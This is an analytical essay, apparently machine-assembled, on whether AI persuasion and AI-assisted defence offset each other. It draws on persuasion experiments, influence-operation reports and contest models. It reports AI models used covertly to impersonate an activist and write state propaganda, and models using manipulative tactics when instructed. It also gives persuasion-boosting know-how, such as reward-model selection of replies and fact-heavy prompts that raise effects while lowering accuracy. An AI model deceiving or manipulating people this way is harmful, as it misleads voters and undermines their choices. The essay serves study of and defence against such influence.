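# AI persuasion and AI-assisted defence when everyone has capable models

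## What would it mean for AI persuasion and AI defence to be evenly matched?

AI persuasion is the use of AI to change what people believe or do by communicating with them. In practice this mostly happens through text, with a chatbot arguing for a policy, a candidate or a charity and fitting each reply to what the person has just written. The same models can also help that person by checking a claim, pointing out a pressure tactic or drafting an answer. It is an open question whether the two uses offset each other once everyone has capable models, and it is hard to answer partly because "evenly matched" can mean several things.

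A hypothetical case helps to distinguish them. A coastal country will vote in six weeks on whether an ally may keep a naval base there. A rival state's intelligence service sets up several thousand accounts that look like local people. An AI model runs each account, chatting with voters about rents, fishing grounds and jet noise, and steering them towards voting no. Every voter has a phone with an AI assistant that can read incoming messages. The assistants run on the same model as the fake accounts, so the two sides are nominally equal.

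Some real uses of AI already resemble the attacking half of this case. CBS News, in *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026), described US midterm campaigns whose chatbots text voters, can hold thousands of conversations a day and sometimes try to change minds. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a covert example. People linked to an exiled Iranian opposition group had the company's model, Claude, read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist and copy his style. They then used it to hold live political conversations with his contacts from a clone of his account. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts were unaware of the deception.

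In 2020, before chatbots made AI persuasion practical, Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, published a speculative post on "persuasion tools" and how fast they might improve relative to countermeasures. He expected societies to become modestly worse at reasoning together. He thought the balance among rival ideologies might not change if they all had equally strong tools, but he doubted that their tools would be equally strong. Beth Barnes's essay *Risks from AI persuasion* warned that AI companions and assistants might gain the kind of influence that friends and partners have. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed as a defence that people have AI that runs on their own devices and is loyal to them, so that nobody faces a super-persuader alone. He could point only to scattered pilots, such as a Taiwanese app that scans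 messages on the user's phone.

### Four terms

Persuasion here means any attempt, honest or not, to change what someone believes or does by communicating with them. For example, an account engages in persuasion when it sends a voter the naval base's accident record and argues for closing the base. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) also uses the word as an umbrella term. It distinguishes persuasion, which the target can at least in theory resist, from coercion, which works through threats and other "irresistible incentives".

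Manipulation is persuasion that works by deceiving people, hiding its aim or exploiting weaknesses in judgment. It would be manipulation for the account to invent a sick child and blame the illness on jet fuel from the base. El-Sayed and colleagues contrast manipulation with rational persuasion, which relies on relevant facts, sound reasons and other trustworthy evidence. They concede that the two are hard to separate in practice, since a fitness coach may cite proven health benefits and shame the client's body in the same session. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) also note in the *International AI Safety Report* that researchers disagree about how to separate harmful manipulation from legitimate influence.

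In the naval-base case, suppose a fake dock worker sends a voter only true statements about the base. The voter would still be misled about who is writing and why, so this is manipulation on the definition used here. A defence that only checks facts would miss it.

Counter-persuasion is anything that reduces the effect of persuasion, such as a warning, a rebuttal, a fact-check or a filter. For example, the assistant might add a note that the photograph of the sick child comes from another country's newspaper. A rebuttal is also an attempt to persuade, so it can mislead too.

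Subversion is hostile action short of war that a state takes inside a rival's territory or politics to weaken the rival or change its policy. States often use influence operations, which are organised and usually covert campaigns to shift opinion or behaviour in a target population. Anthropic found that before Moldova's parliamentary election of September 2025, a former editor-in-chief of the Russian state outlet Sputnik Moldova amplified fabricated claims about the country's president and used Claude to write articles that Russian state media published. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a covert network, probably from China, that campaigned against the building of data centres in the United States. State involvement is less clear in this case, because the network's probable origin in China is weaker evidence than an order from the Chinese government would be.

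### How researchers measure a persuasive effect

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, used a design that is typical of the field. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy stance on three scales from 0 to 100, and the average of the three counted as their attitude. Software then assigned them at random, either to a conversation with a persuader or to a control chat with an AI about a neutral, non-political topic. Afterwards they answered the same three questions again. In its simplest form the calculation is:

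persuasive effect = (change in the persuaded group) − (change in the control group)

If the persuaded group moves from 40 to 52 and the control group from 40 to 41, the persuasive effect is 11 percentage points. The control group is needed because people's answers can drift when they are asked the same question twice, and because 15 minutes with a friendly chatbot might itself change their answers. The published estimates come from a statistical model that also accounts for each person's starting attitude, the issue, the number of earlier conversations, and differences between persuaders and between participants.

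An average shift of 11 points could mean that everyone moved by 11 points, or that one person in nine swung from one end of the scale to the other while the rest stayed put. The difference matters in a referendum because only people who cross the middle change their vote, so Hackenburg and colleagues also counted how many initial opponents ended up in favour.

Percentage points also don't always measure the same thing. In a separate experiment on charitable giving, the same team recorded how much of a £1 bonus participants gave to Save the Children, so one point was one penny. Bengio and colleagues compiled a table of experiments that includes a 40-point effect and a 12-point effect, but the two shouldn't be ranked, because the first is a rise in people's error rate on a task that an AI system was sabotaging and the second is a shift in opinion on policy.

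Two limits of the design matter for the naval-base case. The second measurement usually comes straight after the conversation, but when Hackenburg and colleagues asked their questions again five to ten months later, most of the effect had gone. The participants were also paid volunteers who stayed for a median of 14 minutes, and a stranger's text message will rarely hold someone's attention that long. So the experiment measures the effect on people who pay attention, but not reach, the share of a population that receives a message and attends to it.

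Researchers can measure a defence in the same way by adding a group that faces the persuader with an assistant's help. If the persuader moves unaided people by 10 points and assisted people by 4, the assistant has reduced the effect by 6 points. However, an assistant that warned against every message would score very well on this measure and be useless. A fair test therefore also includes an honest adviser and counts false alarms, which are warnings against honest advice.

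### The offence-defence balance, applied to beliefs

The idea of an even match between attack and defence comes from the study of war. The offence-defence balance describes how much a defender must spend or achieve to offset a given effort by an attacker. The political scientist Robert Jervis developed the theory in 1978 to explain when conflict becomes likely. The more a technology favours defence, the less either side gains by attacking. A common rule of thumb for land war is that an invader needs three times the defender's force.

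Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, shows how many meanings "offense-defense balance" has acquired. It can refer to the likelihood of attack, what each side spends, the damage done, the leverage an aggressor gains, or inconvenience, such as having to remember thirty passwords. He doubts that a single definition is feasible, or even desirable, and thinks it more useful to ask which way a new technology shifts the balance.

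Most of these meanings carry over to persuasion. Spending becomes the cost of moving a thousand voters by one point, compared with the cost of moving them back. Damage becomes a decision that the country would not otherwise have made. The passwords have an equivalent too, because a public that treats every stranger's message as hostile is burdened by its defence, whether or not anyone was trying to fool it.

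The analogy is also loose because persuasion, unlike bombing a harbour, destroys nothing. A voter who has come to dislike the naval base can change her mind again next week, which should help the defender. But the vote takes place on a fixed day, so it doesn't help if she changes her mind afterwards.

Unlike a city wall, the target of persuasion also takes part in the outcome. A voter can ignore a message, argue with it, or forward it to relatives, and she decides whether to have a defence at all. Nobody can protect her for long against messages she likes receiving without controlling what she reads.

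The defender does not want to keep out everything the foreign accounts say about the base. Some of it may be true, and a voter who never hears it is worse informed. It is therefore hard to say what a successful defence would restore. The natural baseline is where opinion would have stood without the operation, but that isn't neutral either because, as Hackenburg and colleagues observe, much ordinary political advocacy is already selective or misleading. A workable definition is that the sides are evenly matched if the defender, with resources similar to the attacker's, can bring opinion back to roughly where it would have been without blocking honest argument.

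Lohn lists several advantages that attackers have in cyber conflict, including the freedom to choose whom to strike, when, and to what end. The intelligence service has the same freedom. It can pick undecided voters, wait for the last week, and aim only to keep supporters of the base from voting. Lohn also notes that a hacker may need only one way in, but this advantage carries over less well to persuasion. An operation against a referendum has to sway many thousands of voters, although one aimed at a single minister would need to succeed only once.

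### Equal models, equal use, equal access

"Everyone has capable models" means that there is model parity, with equally good AI systems on the two sides. Parity is easier to reach with open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone can run or alter them on their own machines. A voter can then have the same model as an intelligence service, but the service also escapes supervision. Anthropic could ban the accounts it caught because they used Claude through the company, whereas attackers with a capable open-weight model can work offline and without oversight, as Bengio and colleagues point out in their discussion of cyberattacks. Where both sides rent their models instead, the suppliers can also affect the balance. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that these companies could tilt a contest by deciding which positions their systems will argue for, even if every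 user has the same access.

Use parity means that both sides use their models to the same extent. In the naval-base case they do not. The service runs its model in every conversation, because those conversations are its whole operation. The voter has to turn the assistant on, leave it on and read its notes for six weeks, on a subject she may not care about. The gaps between countries are wider still. Bengio and colleagues estimate that in early 2026 more than half the population used AI in some countries, while probably under 10 per cent did in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

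Having a capable AI assistant also doesn't guarantee a defence against persuasion. In October 2026 a fake video with links to Russia falsely accused James Talarico, a US Senate candidate in Texas, of misconduct. Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated its falsehoods, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. Voters who asked those tools about the story could have ended up worse off than if they hadn't asked.

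Access parity means that both sides can reach the same people and hold their attention. Bengio and colleagues note that putting content before people often costs more than generating it, and two of the operations that Anthropic uncovered show how much distribution matters. A French advertising agency, which had to find its own readers, used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages. Most of the articles drew little visible response. A Russian operator in the Central African Republic used Claude to write material for a local FM station in Bangui, which broadcast it every day. On a six-step scale of how far an operation spreads, Anthropic put the agency at two and the radio operation at four. Anthropic sees such campaigns while people are still building them and stopped some before they could gather an audience, so its cases may understate how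 far the campaigns would have spread.

The defender is also limited by what it can access. An assistant on a voter's phone doesn't know what the voter hears on the radio, or from a cousin who spent the evening chatting with an AI posing as a dock worker.

Some invented numbers show how far the three parities can come apart. Let *r* be the share of voters whom the operation reaches, *p* the share of those in whose conversations an assistant is both switched on and able to read the messages, and *E₀* and *E₁* the persuasive effects without and with its help. The average shift across the whole electorate is then:

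shift = *r* × [(1 − *p*) × *E₀* + *p* × *E₁*]

Suppose the operation reaches one voter in five, and moves unprotected people by 10 points and protected people by 4. The electorate shifts by 2 points if nobody has an assistant, and by 0.8 if an assistant is present in every conversation. If 30 per cent of voters keep the assistant on, and half of their conversations with the operation run through apps the assistant cannot read, it covers 15 per cent of the operation's conversations (*p* = 0.15). The electorate then shifts by 1.82 points, so the assistant reduces the overall effect by 9 per cent, although it reduces the effect by 60 per cent in the conversations it covers.

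A better model would not help much. Even with a perfect assistant (*E₁* = 0), the shift would still be 1.7 points. If 90 per cent of voters switched on the mediocre assistant instead, the shift would fall to 1.46 points. These figures overstate how well the defence works, because they are based on the assumption that the intelligence service picks its targets without regard to who has an assistant running.

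## How persuasive are AI models, and where does their effect come from?

The 10-point effect assumed above for an unprotected voter is close to what researchers measure when an AI model discusses policy with someone who has agreed to talk. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI had a persuasive effect of about 13 points. It persuaded 48 per cent of people who initially opposed a policy to support it, while human persuaders managed between 24 and 34 per cent.

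### AI against expert humans

Hackenburg and colleagues ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. They preregistered all four, which means that they filed their plans before collecting any data. In the first three, a persuader exchanged typed messages with a participant about one of ten British policy proposals. Nobody told the participants whether they were talking to a person or a machine. The AI side consisted of leading models of the time, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, with instructions to persuade by providing information. The human side got progressively harder to beat:

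| Human persuaders | Background | Persuasive effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 online survey workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 fundraisers with a median of about 10,000 career conversations | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Selected laypeople | 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 people who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition | 8.3 | 4.6 |
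| Coached elite debaters | 43 of the same debaters after training against the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters, four of them world champions, voted on which policies everyone would argue about, spent an average of eight paid hours on research, and competed for a top prize of £1,000. For the coached round, they got two four-hour sessions with a tool built around the AI that had beaten them. They could practise against the AI, see how far each of their old conversations had moved the other person, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages with more facts, but their gain of one point was too small to distinguish from chance. None of the 275 people who acted as persuaders in the first two experiments had an estimated effect above the AI's average.

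The team also tested whether AI could persuade people to give money, not just change their survey answers. Eighteen canvassers from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for Save the Children competed against Claude Opus 4.6 to persuade people to donate to the charity from a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. This is strong evidence that the effect goes beyond polite survey answers, though giving away part of an unexpected £1 is very different from changing one's vote.

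### Speed and the supply of claims

The most obvious difference between the two sides was how much they wrote and how quickly. An elite debater took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. Hackenburg and colleagues suspected that this explained the AI's lead, because a persuader who writes that much can present many more facts.

To test the idea, the researchers added a "constrained" condition in which the same models had to wait about 92 seconds before each reply and keep it to roughly the length of a debater's message. The AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points and a margin of error of less than two points either way. The conversations still ran for as many turns as before, so the lead did not disappear because people left early.

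The restriction cut the number of checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Consistent with this, participants scored the slowed AI almost 12 points lower on the strength of its arguments and on how much they had learned, but only 6 or 7 points lower on how understood they felt and how much they enjoyed the chat. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect. Once the researchers allowed for the number of claims, they no longer found a clear difference between AI and people.

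The constrained condition shows that speed and length matter, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the claims, since a shorter message also has less room for explanation or rapport. The number of claims doesn't explain everything either. On the team's figures, the coached debaters made only four or five claims per conversation but matched a slowed AI that made about 12, so each of their claims seems to have had more effect. Additional claims also have diminishing returns, because the slowed AI lost two-thirds of its claims but less than a third of its effect.

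It is also unclear why extra claims help. Each might add a little weight, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that convinces a particular person. People might also take the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong. Hackenburg and colleagues could not tell these explanations apart. The difference matters to a defender, who could feasibly answer the one argument that convinced someone but not 37 of them.

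Some of the AI's lead probably depends on the rules of the experiment. The platform blocked copying and pasting, and human persuaders could not type while waiting for a reply. Outside the experiment, a human propagandist could paste in prepared paragraphs and type while waiting.

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) examined the same question in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*. Before Canada's 2025 federal election, they had chatbots argue for either Mark Carney or Pierre Poilievre, and told some of the chatbots to avoid facts and evidence. The pro-Poilievre chatbot raised the share of people intending to vote for him by 7.2 points when it used facts, but by only 2.5 points when it avoided them. For Carney, and for both candidates in a similar Polish experiment, the researchers found no clear difference in voting intentions between chatbots with and without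 facts. The information account is therefore well supported for attitude change on policy, but support is patchier for choices between politicians.

### What makes one model more persuasive than another

If the supply of claims matters so much, we also need to know how easily one side in a contest between equals can get a model that supplies more of them. The largest body of evidence on this comes from *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), in which 19 models argued with British adults about 707 political issues. Its three experiments add up to 76,977 participants, although some people may have taken part in more than one.

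Larger models were slightly more persuasive. Each tenfold increase in the computing power used for training was associated with a gain of about 1.6 points. Post-training, the further training that turns a raw text predictor into a usable assistant, could make a bigger difference. The researchers compared two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in August 2024 and March 2025, that they believed to be the same size. The later version was 3.5 points more persuasive, more than the estimated gain from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

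The models were also more persuasive when told to concentrate on facts and evidence, moving people by 10.6 points on average, compared with 8.3 when told simply to be as persuasive as possible. Instructions based on established techniques such as reframing an issue in terms of the listener's moral values did worse than the simple instruction. Giving the model information about the person added less than half a point.

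The researchers also tried to train persuasiveness directly. Training a model to imitate successful conversations brought no clear gain. They had more success with a reward model, a second AI system that predicts how far a reply will shift someone's opinion. At each turn, the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies, and the reward model picked the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model small enough to run on a good laptop, from about 6 points to about 9, level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

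In the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg presented this result as proof that very small, widely available models can be as persuasive as huge proprietary ones. The result does narrow the gap between rich and poor attackers, but the small model relied on a reward model to choose its replies. That reward model was a version of GPT-4o, which the team had trained through OpenAI's service on 56,283 conversations with recorded changes of opinion. An attacker who wanted to avoid detection would need an open-weight substitute for it and a comparable set of conversations. The UK AI Security Institute, the government body that supported the work, doesn't allow its researchers to share such transcripts with outsiders, partly because people could use them to train persuasive models.

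The same technique added only about 0.6 points for models that already had extensive commercial post-training. These models may gain less because their draft replies are more alike, which gives the reward model less variety to choose from.

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared models from four companies in two experiments with 19,145 participants in total. Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok the least. In the first experiment, Claude Sonnet 4 raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower in-state rate of college tuition by 22 points, and Grok 4 raised it by 19. A campaign limited to the weakest of these models would therefore be at only a modest disadvantage. No chatbot in the first experiment refused to argue the position it was given, so a persuader would not have had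 to look for a company with laxer rules.

Chen and colleagues used the same fact-heavy prompt as the British team and found no overall benefit. GPT-4.1 did markedly worse with it (an effect of 13 points instead of 17). This is still consistent with the idea that models persuade by supplying many claims, since a model can supply plenty of facts without being told to, and the chatbots in this study already wrote about 600 words per conversation. The result suggests that the best instructions depend on the model, so a persuader would have to retest them with each new release.

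More persuasive settings also tended to produce less accurate arguments. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues checked 466,769 claims with an AI system that could search the web, and compared a sample of its ratings with those of professional fact-checkers. The system rated 81 per cent of the claims as accurate. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to concentrate on information, the share of its claims rated accurate fell from 78 to 62 per cent. They estimated that a system combining all the most persuasive settings would move people by 15.9 points and make about 22 claims per conversation, 30 per cent of them inaccurate, compared with an average of 16 per cent across their experiments.

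Lin and colleagues found that chatbots arguing for the right-leaning candidate made more inaccurate claims in the United States, Canada and Poland, even though the researchers had told them to stick to facts. Twelve other models showed the same imbalance when the team had them write opening messages for Donald Trump and Kamala Harris. Fact-checking will also miss some misleading arguments. David Rand, a senior author of both the British and the election research, warns in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) that arguments built on accurate claims "can still mislead by omission".

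### Candidates, ballot measures and adverts

People's views on policy are fairly easy to change, because many people have never thought hard about policy questions. Opinions of presidential candidates are more settled, and Lin and colleagues found smaller effects on them. In the weeks before the 2024 US election, about 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that supported Trump or Harris. According to Polskie Radio, the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 2.3 points towards him. These effects are still roughly four times those that earlier experiments found for video adverts in the 2016 and 2020 campaigns.

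The shifts were larger in Canada and Poland, where they averaged ten points, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs*. A smaller experiment with 500 people also produced double-digit changes on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. Scientific American reported that people who knew less about politics were the easiest to persuade. A referendum on a naval base is probably more like the ballot measure than the contest between Trump and Harris, since most voters would start without a firm opinion or a party to follow.

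Rand said in an email to the news agency AFP, quoted in The Star's *Studies* (2025), that about one in ten respondents in Canada and Poland, and one in 25 in the United States, switched their stated vote. Canadians who talked to the pro-Carney chatbot were 8.4 points more likely to say they would vote for him than those who talked to the pro-Poilievre chatbot, but this gap combines the effects of two chatbots persuading people in opposite directions. The pro-Carney chatbot raised his vote by 5.0 points from before the conversation to after it, which is a better guide to what one persuader can achieve alone.

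For comparison, *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) puts the realistic effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one point. That figure comes from other studies with other participants. Chen and colleagues made a direct comparison by randomly assigning people to either a chatbot or a 30-to-60-second video of a person making the case on college tuition. The video increased the share of supporters by 13.5 points and the chatbots increased it by 20.3. Both numbers look large next to the other results because they count everyone who crossed into agreement, however slightly. The comparison also favours the chatbot, since a seven-turn conversation takes several times as long as the video. The experiment doesn't provide the effect per minute of a voter's attention, which a campaign planner would want to know.

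AI models seem to be more persuasive in conversation than through a written message. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had some participants read a 200-word persuasive message by GPT-4o and others discuss the issue with the model. The discussion was 41 per cent more persuasive. With GPT-4.5 the difference was 52 per cent.

### Manipulative tactics

Most of these experiments asked models to persuade with facts, but a hostile service would have no reason to limit itself to facts. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) tested what happens when a model is allowed to manipulate. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* reports nine studies on public policy, finance and health, with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India.

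Gemini 3 Pro had a hidden goal in every conversation. In one condition the researchers told it to use specific manipulative tactics. In another they didn't mention such tactics and told it not to deceive people or invent misinformation. A control group read information cards instead. Afterwards participants reported their beliefs again and could act on them, including by committing money.

The model could change both beliefs and behaviour, and it used manipulative tactics when told to, but how often it used them did not consistently predict how well it succeeded. This fits the finding that much of the persuasive effect comes from the volume of information, but doesn't establish it, because the measure of success covers honest and manipulative persuasion together. A defence that looks only for manipulative wording could therefore miss a persuader that succeeds in other ways.

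The control group's cards were slanted too, so Akbulut and colleagues measured what the conversation added to one-sided reading. This is a stricter test than comparing the conversation with small talk. Results differed between the three topics and between countries, and the researchers caution against assuming that findings from one region will hold in another. That caution applies to nearly all the evidence here, most of which comes from British and American participants.

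### How long the effects last

To change a vote, the effect of persuasion has to last until the vote is cast. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues contacted people again a month after they had talked to GPT-4o and found that 36 to 42 per cent of the original shift remained. Lin and colleagues estimated that about a third remained after slightly more than a month in the United States. Their estimate is less secure because it is based on whether individuals who had changed their minds still held their new position. When they instead compared the two groups' candidate preferences at the follow-up, the remaining difference was too small to distinguish from zero.

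In the longest follow-up, from September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed their participants again after five to ten months. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on donations after four and a half months.

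The effects of AI persuasion fade, but apparently no faster than those of human persuaders, and some trace can last for most of a year. These results shouldn't be combined into a single curve, because the models and issues differed, but they suggest that someone who talked to a fake account early in the six-week naval-base campaign would have lost more than half of the shift by polling day. The intelligence service would do better to start late or talk to the same people repeatedly. Nobody has yet tested whether repeated conversations sustain the effect or increase it, and for an account that poses as a friend, this may matter more than the size of the first shift.

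### Conditions that favour the persuader

Most participants in these studies were paid volunteers, and Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that people who would never agree to such a conversation might react differently. The conversations were also short, typically 8 to 15 minutes, and took place in writing between strangers. Canvassers normally work face to face, where an AI's typing speed would not help.

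However, some features of the experiments may have made the AI less persuasive. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) notes that participants in the election experiments knew the chatbot would try to persuade them. Targets of a covert operation do not know this. The persuaders also had no time to build trust. The fake dock worker in the naval-base case could spend weeks chatting about football and diesel prices before mentioning the referendum, and no experiment described here tests the effect of doing that.

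The largest difference from real politics is that participants heard from only one side. When someone heard 37 claims in favour of a policy, nobody was there to dispute them. Vargiu and Nai point out that real voters receive many conflicting messages and can ignore whichever they like. In the naval-base case, the government and the local unions would both be texting the same voters, quite possibly using the same model.

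## If both sides use AI persuaders, do they cancel out?

Suppose the government in the naval-base case answers the foreign accounts with its own chatbots, which run on the same model, reach the same voters and hold the same number of conversations. If one side moves people 10 points towards closing the base and the other moves them 10 points towards keeping it, opinion may end up where it began, at least on average. But opponents are rarely exactly equal, so we also need to know what happens to a small lead when AI makes both sides much more powerful.

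### Two models of a contest

Economists describe contests with formulas that turn each side's effort into its chance of winning. Effort can mean money, staff or, in this case, the number of conversations that a side's chatbots hold. The traditional formula comes from Gordon Tullock's work on rent-seeking, which means spending resources to win favours such as a government licence. In its simplest version, if side A makes an effort of *a* and side B an effort of *b*, then:

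A's chance of winning = *a* / (*a* + *b*)

This is the ratio form, because only the ratio between the two efforts matters. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, proposed an alternative in which only the difference matters:

A's chance of winning = 1 / (1 + exp(−*k*(*a* − *b*)))

Here exp is the exponential function, and *k* sets how much a given lead matters. Hirshleifer counted election campaigns, wars, strikes and lawsuits among the contests that such formulas describe.

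Suppose A's effort is 6 and B's is 4, and set *k* to 0.2 so that both formulas start from the same odds. AI might then multiply each side's effort by ten, or it might add the same amount, say 50, to each:

| A's chance of winning | 6 against 4 | Both multiplied by ten (60 against 40) | 50 added to both (56 against 54) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio form | 60% | 60% | 51% |
| Difference form | 60% | 98% | 60% |

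If AI lets every campaign worker do the work of ten, the odds stay the same in the ratio form, but A's modest lead becomes near-certain victory in the difference form. AI might instead give each side the same amount of new capacity, as a free chatbot would if it worked equally well for a village association and a ministry. The weaker side then almost catches up in the ratio form, but its odds don't change in the difference form. So we can't tell whether AI would help the leader or the underdog just from knowing that both sides have the same AI.

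Hirshleifer thought the ratio form suited battles on open ground, where both armies have full information and their weapons never lose effectiveness. He thought the difference form suited wars in which the loser can retreat to a refuge, information is poor, and the winner gets tired or distracted. A side that makes no effort has no chance of winning under the ratio form, however small its opponent's effort, but under the difference form, with *k* still at 0.2, it has a 31 per cent chance against an effort of 4.

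Some voters never open a stranger's message, and others will vote with their party or family whatever a chatbot writes to them. A government that stayed silent about the naval base would therefore keep some of its supporters, as in the difference form. But voters' attention is limited, which favours the ratio form. Suppose A sends three messages about the base for every two from B, and a voter reads ten a day, picked at random from those that arrive. About six will come from A and four from B, whether the two sides send dozens or thousands.

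To give A an overwhelming lead, the difference form also has to assume that A's fiftieth argument is worth as much as its fifth. This seems doubtful for persuasion, because additional claims had diminishing returns in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues.

Even the ratio form doesn't guarantee a close result. Hirshleifer's formulas can describe either a side's chance of winning the whole prize or its share of the prize. If the two campaigns split the votes six to four in A's favour, A wins the referendum outright.

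### What the audience adds

Neither formula includes the people whom the two sides are trying to persuade. Skaperdas and Vaidya (2009) add them to the model in *Persuasion as a Contest*. Their main example is a court that hears a plaintiff and a defendant, but they intend the argument to cover voters and consumers too. Each side spends money to produce evidence. The court starts with a belief about who is right and updates it by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. It takes the evidence at face value and ignores how much each side spent on it.

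If more spending reliably produces stronger evidence, the result is a version of the ratio form. Let *q* be the audience's initial belief that A is right, and let *t* measure how easily A can find evidence compared with B. In the simplest case, the audience's final belief in A's position is:

*q* × *t* × *a* / [*q* × *t* × *a* + (1 − *q*) × (1 − *t*) × *b*]

If the audience is undecided and evidence is equally easy for both sides to find (*q* = *t* = 0.5), this reduces to *a* / (*a* + *b*). But if the audience initially gives A's position a 30 per cent chance of being right, efforts of 6 and 4 raise that to only 39 per cent, so A is still likely to lose despite making more effort. Multiplying both efforts by ten does not change the result. Skaperdas and Vaidya represent the advantage of being right by setting *t* above one half for the side that is right, but whether honest persuaders have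 such an advantage in practice is a separate question.

They get a different result when finding evidence is partly luck. Each side now either finds one convincing piece of evidence or finds nothing, and spending more raises its chance of success. In the symmetrical case:

A's chance of winning = ½ + (*α*/2) × [*h*(*a*) − *h*(*b*)]

Here *h* is a side's chance of finding its evidence, and *α* measures how strongly such evidence sways the audience. This is also a difference form, but the difference is between two probabilities, each capped at 100 per cent. Suppose A's effort of 6 gives it a 45 per cent chance of finding its evidence, the other side's effort of 4 gives it a 33 per cent chance, and *α* is 0.8. A then wins 55 per cent of the time. If both sides put in ten times the effort, both are almost certain to find their evidence, and A's chance of winning might drop to 51 per cent.

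This may describe a contest between AI persuaders better than Hirshleifer's curve does. A capable model can quickly find most of the good arguments for either side of a familiar question, so an opponent with ten times the budget can't find many more. On this view, better AI makes the sides more evenly matched as long as they are competing on arguments, but not if the larger budget buys something else, such as a daily radio slot.

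### Experiments with competing messages

Political scientists have tested what happens when people hear both sides, mostly with messages written by humans. In *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies*, Chong and Druckman (2007) studied opinions on limits to urban growth and on an extremist group's right to hold a rally. They varied the frames people saw, which are ways of presenting an issue that put one consideration first, such as free speech or public safety for the rally. Competition changed the effects of frames but did not eliminate them, and a frame's quality mattered more than how often people encountered it. This is a problem for any formula that measures effort by the number of messages, because a side that sends a weak argument ten times may gain very little.

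In *Dynamic Public Opinion* (2010), Chong and Druckman varied the timing as well. Opposing messages neutralised each other when people received them together. When the messages came days or weeks apart, most people gave more weight to the later one, because the effect of the earlier one had faded. But people who thought carefully about the first message tended to stick with it.

Timing alone could give one side an advantage even if both use the same AI persuader. Suppose a government and a network of foreign accounts back opposite sides in a referendum, and each moves voters 10 points towards its side. Suppose also that 40 per cent of the effect survives for a month, roughly as Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found for conversations with GPT-4o. If the government's chatbots talk to voters a month before the referendum and the foreign accounts talk to them the day before, the government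 has 4 points left on polling day and the accounts have 10. Assuming the effects add up, the accounts finish 6 points ahead for the same effort.

John Zaller's *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992) argues that people must receive a message and then accept it for it to change their opinion. People who follow politics closely receive more messages, but also reject more of those that conflict with their loyalties. These attentive citizens tend to move towards a shared position when politicians largely agree, but those on the left and right tend to move apart when information comes from both sides, which can leave average opinion unchanged. Two opposing AI campaigns could likewise leave the polls on the naval base unchanged while making supporters and opponents harder to reconcile.

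Evidence from real elections suggests that out-advertising an opponent brings modest gains. Spenkuch and Toniatti (2018), in *Political Advertising and Election Results*, compared neighbouring US counties that lay in different television markets and so received different numbers of presidential campaign adverts between 2004 and 2012. A one-standard-deviation increase in a party's advertising advantage, a fairly large but not unusual change, raised its lead in vote share by about half a percentage point. The total amount of advertising had almost no effect on turnout. These results fit the idea that most of the two sides' spending cancels out and only the imbalance affects the vote. They cannot establish which contest formula is right, however, because the analysis measured the imbalance as the difference between the two sides' advertising.

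Like the AI experiments described earlier, the more recent *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI persuader without a rival. GPT-5 argued with Americans about statements such as "Social media are making people stupid" and, in some conditions, about personal decisions such as leaving a job. In most conversations, participants reported their level of agreement after every message instead of only at the start and end.

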